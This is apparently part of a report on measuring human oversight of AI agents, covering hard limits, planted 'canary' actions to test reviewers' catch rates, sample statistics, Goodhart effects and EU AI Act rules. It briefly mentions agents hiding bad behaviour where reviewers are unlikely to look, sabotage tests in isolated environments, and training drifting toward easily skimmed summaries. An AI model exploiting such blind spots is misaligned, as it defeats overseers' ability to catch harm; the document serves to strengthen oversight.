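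A fixed limit is a rule that applies whatever the reviewer thinks of a particular action. Anthropic calls its version "hard denies". It designed auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets outside the organisation, and customers can add their own rules. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. These rules work only if the software recognises the action. A stricter limit removes the agent's ability to take the action, for example by withholding the payment system's password. Fixed limits block some legitimate work, so they suit actions that are rarely needed and hard to undo.

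### How confidence alone can do harm

Suppose an agent takes 50 bad actions a month. Reviewers catch 25 of them, and a second check of the approved work catches 10 more, so 15 get through. The company then introduces an interface that makes reviewers more confident but leaves their catch rate at 50%. Managers hear that reviewers are more confident and drop the second check to save money. Now 25 bad actions get through each month, two-thirds more than before.

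In general, the number that get through is:

L = N × (1 − H) × (1 − S)

The number of bad actions that get past both the reviewers and the second check is L = N × (1 − H) × (1 − S), where N is the number of bad actions, H is the reviewers' catch rate, and S is the share of the reviewers' misses that the second check catches. Here N is 50, H is 0.5 and S is 0.4, so L is 50 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 15. Without the second check, reviewers would have to catch 35 of the 50, or 70%, to keep L at 15. Managers should ask for evidence that the reviewers' catch rate has risen from 50% to 70% before they drop the check.

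Limiting the second check to approvals that reviewers gave with low confidence can fail in a similar way. Suppose the check still catches 40% of the bad actions it covers. With the old interface, reviewers give low confidence ratings to 20 of the 25 bad actions they miss, so the check catches eight and 17 get through. With the new interface, they give low ratings to only five of the 25, so the check catches two and 23 get through. In the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, a second check limited to confidence ratings below 4 out of 5 would have covered only nine of the 43 missed defects.

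Asking reviewers would not settle whether they still need the second check. In a preliminary study with 12 people, Dissanayake and colleagues found that users accepted plausible work without evaluating it thoroughly and recognised these lapses only afterwards.

Misplaced confidence could also affect the agent itself, because developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users disapprove. Mitchell and colleagues describe the risk of a feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve quickly, the developer treats their approvals as successes, and training then favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. This could happen without anyone intending it. They propose auditing approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality. The catch rate for planted actions could be that measure. If approvals rise while the catch rate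 stays flat, the developer has little reason to treat the extra approvals as a sign of better work.

### Planting bad actions in live work

A staged comparison can help a team choose between two displays, but it doesn't show what reviewers catch in an ordinary week. Dhanorkar and colleagues criticise oversight research as disconnected from practice because it relies on conceptual arguments and controlled studies, mostly of artificial checking tasks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) draws a similar distinction for one of its 14 proposed measures for tracking how far AI takes over AI research. A company would instruct an AI system to sabotage work in an isolated environment and report the percentage of sabotage actions that its oversight systems detect. According to the paper, this indicates the capacity for oversight but doesn't quite measure the oversight achieved.

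Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors, which they call "canaries", in the agent's output during use to see whether the reviewer catches them.

Spain's AI supervisory agency is more cautious. In a non-binding guide to human oversight, AESIA (2025) recommends a "forced error" mode, in which a system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether staff are overconfident. AESIA allows this mode only in test environments, because using it on a live system could cause a real error. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to reject it and enter the correct one.

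That objection is decisive for an insulin pump, where a planted dose could reach a patient if one safeguard failed. For such systems, the test should run on a separate copy with realistic cases, which AESIA allows at any time. Planting test cases in live work is easier to defend where the organisation can reliably block the action and a short interruption does no harm.

#### Keeping the planted action from taking effect

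Testers can plant a fake action in an approval prompt by changing only the displayed text, but in live work the real action still needs a decision. The interface should therefore reveal the test as soon as the reviewer responds, then show the real action and ask again. If it reused the first answer, a reviewer who approved a planted deletion might approve the real command without seeing it.

For a receipt or review pane, the whole planted session can come from an isolated system and join the reviewer's normal queue. Software outside the agent should keep a list of planted items and refuse to execute them. Any failure in that software should block the item.

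A reviewer's response to a planted action can also do damage. A reviewer who believes customer data has leaked might shut down a service or call the customer. The interface should therefore reveal the test before the reviewer can take any further step, and whoever handles emergencies should be able to check whether a report concerns a planted item. Testers should not plant anything during a real incident. They should also keep planted actions out of training data and out of the agent's working record, where the agent might build on them.

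#### How often, and who knows

Each planted action takes up reviewers' time and makes bad actions seem more common. Suppose ten reviewers each judge 200 actions a day, or 40,000 in a month of 20 working days. Planting one action per 1,000 gives 40 a month, or about four per reviewer. After three months, the team has 120 results. If reviewers caught 60 of them, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is about 41% to 59%, which is precise enough to show a large change.

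If one in 1,000 of the agent's own actions is also bad, this rate of planting doubles the number of bad actions reviewers see, which may make them somewhat more alert. A lower rate would disturb their work less, but the test would take longer. The team should keep the rate steady and the timing random, because a burst of planted actions just after a new interface launches could make the interface look better than it is.

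All reviewers should know that test items are planted, but not when or which ones. Only the people who write, insert and block the items need those details. Neither the interface's designers nor a manager whose bonus depends on the result should choose the items. Customers who oversee their own agents should be able to decline the planted items, since the agent is working on their property.

#### Feedback and consent

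Reviewers need to know immediately that an item was planted, whether or not they caught it, just as airport screeners are told when they spot a projected threat. The explanation can come later. If the team is still comparing two interfaces, detailed feedback could affect the results, so the team can wait until the comparison ends and then go through examples of each type of error with everyone.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed canary could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining, but one miss is weak evidence that a reviewer's judgement has declined. A reviewer who normally catches half of the canaries would trigger the response about half the time. A fall in the whole team's catch rate or a long run of misses is a better reason to act.

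Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers can reuse the data to evaluate staff. An organisation that wants reviewers' goodwill should agree with them before it starts what it will record, who can see individual results and when it will delete them. It should also agree not to use the results for pay or discipline. Reviewers should be able to challenge an item they think was acceptable. They are also more likely to see the point of the programme if the organisation tells them what it changed as a result.

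### What small numbers allow

A perfect score on a few planted actions proves less than it seems to. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching n independent planted actions without a miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 catches out of 30, m is 9.5%. A quick approximation is 3 ÷ n, which gives 10%.

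| Planted actions, all caught | Highest miss rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If 200 real bad actions a year reach these reviewers, they could catch all 30 planted ones and still miss about 19 of the real ones. One miss in 30 raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 15%. These limits also hold only if the planted actions are as hard to catch as the real ones, and they don't cover false alarms.

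Results for individuals are even less certain. Suppose all ten reviewers in the earlier example are equally good and catch half of the planted actions. Each sees four a month, so each has a 1 in 16 chance of missing all four. The chance that at least one of the ten misses all four in a given month is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰, or 48%. A manager would therefore see a reviewer score zero in about half of all months, even though that reviewer is as good as the others.

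### How the measure goes wrong

Mitchell and colleagues warn that measures of reviewers' behaviour are subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Reviewers, designers and managers can each make the catch rate less reliable by aiming for it.

Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted items, or tell one another that this month's items all involve email. To detect this, testers can compare catch rates for new and reused items. They can also check whether real errors have become rarer in approved work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes a measure of this kind, the share of an AI's finished work that turns out to have defects, reported separately for each level of oversight.

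That check takes a lot of work because it needs a large sample. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are bad and reviewers catch half of them, so about 0.5% of approved actions are bad. If the catch rate for planted actions rises to 80% and the improvement carries over to real ones, that share should fall to about 0.2%. In a random sample of 1,000 approved actions, auditors would expect to find about five bad ones before the change and two after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 actions, they would expect about 25 and 10. The auditors would miss some errors too, so they should use the same methods both times.

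Designers may fit the display to the planted items. If every planted leak goes to an address outside the company, colouring outside addresses red will raise the catch rate, but it won't help with a report sent to the wrong colleague. Testers can guard against this by withholding some cases from the designers, but only if they report the results on those cases separately. Anthropic's fall from 12% to 7% combines attacks that Apollo had shared with attacks it had withheld, so it is weaker evidence of general improvement than a figure for the withheld attacks alone.

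Managers may use the scores to punish reviewers. Reviewers who fear punishment for a miss can protect themselves by refusing more actions, which raises both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. They also have more reason to share what they know about the planted items. Punishment may also be unfair, because the reviewers are often not the cause of the misses. Passi and Singh warn that users of agents risk becoming "liability sponges", who absorb the blame for failures that others shaped. They recommend that organisations assign oversight only to people who have the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. If most reviewers miss the same planted action, the organisation should first examine the display and the workload.

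Detailed results also need protection. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent able to predict what a reviewer is unlikely to inspect could hide bad behaviour there. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* similarly considers overall detection rates less sensitive than breakdowns that would reveal particular attack methods. A company can therefore publish its catch rates for broad categories while keeping the individual cases secret.

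### What the law and standards ask

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including some used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Article 14, which Langer and colleagues reproduce in full, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". The design must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limitations, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in areas such as law enforcement.

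Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to a legal talk summarised in the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, private end users have no such duty. Article 14 covers a coding or shopping agent only if it counts as high-risk.

Article 14 doesn't set a minimum catch rate or specify how a provider should prove that oversight is effective. A reviewer could be well aware of automation bias, as the article requires, and still miss half of all bad actions.

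The high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amending law adopted in 2026 postponed them, partly because technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

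Once the EU has formally published a "harmonised" standard, the law presumes that any system following it meets the corresponding requirements. By October 2026, the EU had published only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The standard on human oversight is still a draft, with public comments accepted until 7 October 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. DIN's contents list for the draft includes a clause called "Testing for automation bias". The clause takes up less than a page, so it is unlikely to set out a detailed test. Its heading suggests that providers may have to test for the problem, but does not establish that they will have to measure or report a catch rate.

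The standards organisations ISO and IEC are also preparing international guidance on human oversight of AI systems. Their draft, listed in DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment until February 2026.

AESIA's forced-error mode comes closest to a test with planted bad actions. The guide advises organisations to analyse how staff respond to the deliberate errors, and providers to document the mode in their manuals, but it doesn't set a minimum catch rate. Checking only that controls exist is further from such a test. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches Article 14 with verification methods, such as confirming that an operator can take control at any time and that the system records its actions. It also includes assessing whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary. Planted actions could help with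 that assessment.

There are reasons why regulators have not set a threshold for effective oversight. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that one is hard to specify when there is no ground truth for what is "safe enough". Planted actions make it possible to measure a catch rate, but not to determine how many misses society should accept. A catch rate of 70% may be more than enough for misnamed files and far too low for drug doses. A rate measured in one workplace may also not apply in another.

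Regulators could still require providers to measure and disclose a catch rate without setting a minimum. Langer and colleagues describe such a test, in which staff monitor a system for a set time while testers record whether the staff detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override decisions correctly. Because the test is expensive, they suggest combining it with checklists and using it where a checklist is inconclusive. They warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

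### What a maker should publish

A maker that says its tool improves oversight should publish enough for buyers to judge the claim. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that organisations with strong detection rates might share their results selectively, so the maker should include tests that went badly. A useful account would state:

- which versions of the interface and agent the maker tested, what control it used, and who ran the test
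- how many reviewers took part, how experienced they were, and what they knew about the test
- how many bad and acceptable actions they judged in each category, how the testers chose them, and whether the designers had seen them
- the catch rate and false-alarm rate with each interface, with raw counts and confidence intervals
- the catch rate when the interface's own summary was wrong
- average confidence on catches and on misses, and the number of high-confidence misses
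- the time per review and, for approval prompts, the share of bad actions stopped before they took effect
- how an automated check performed alone on the same actions
- the results of every other test of the tool, including any in live use
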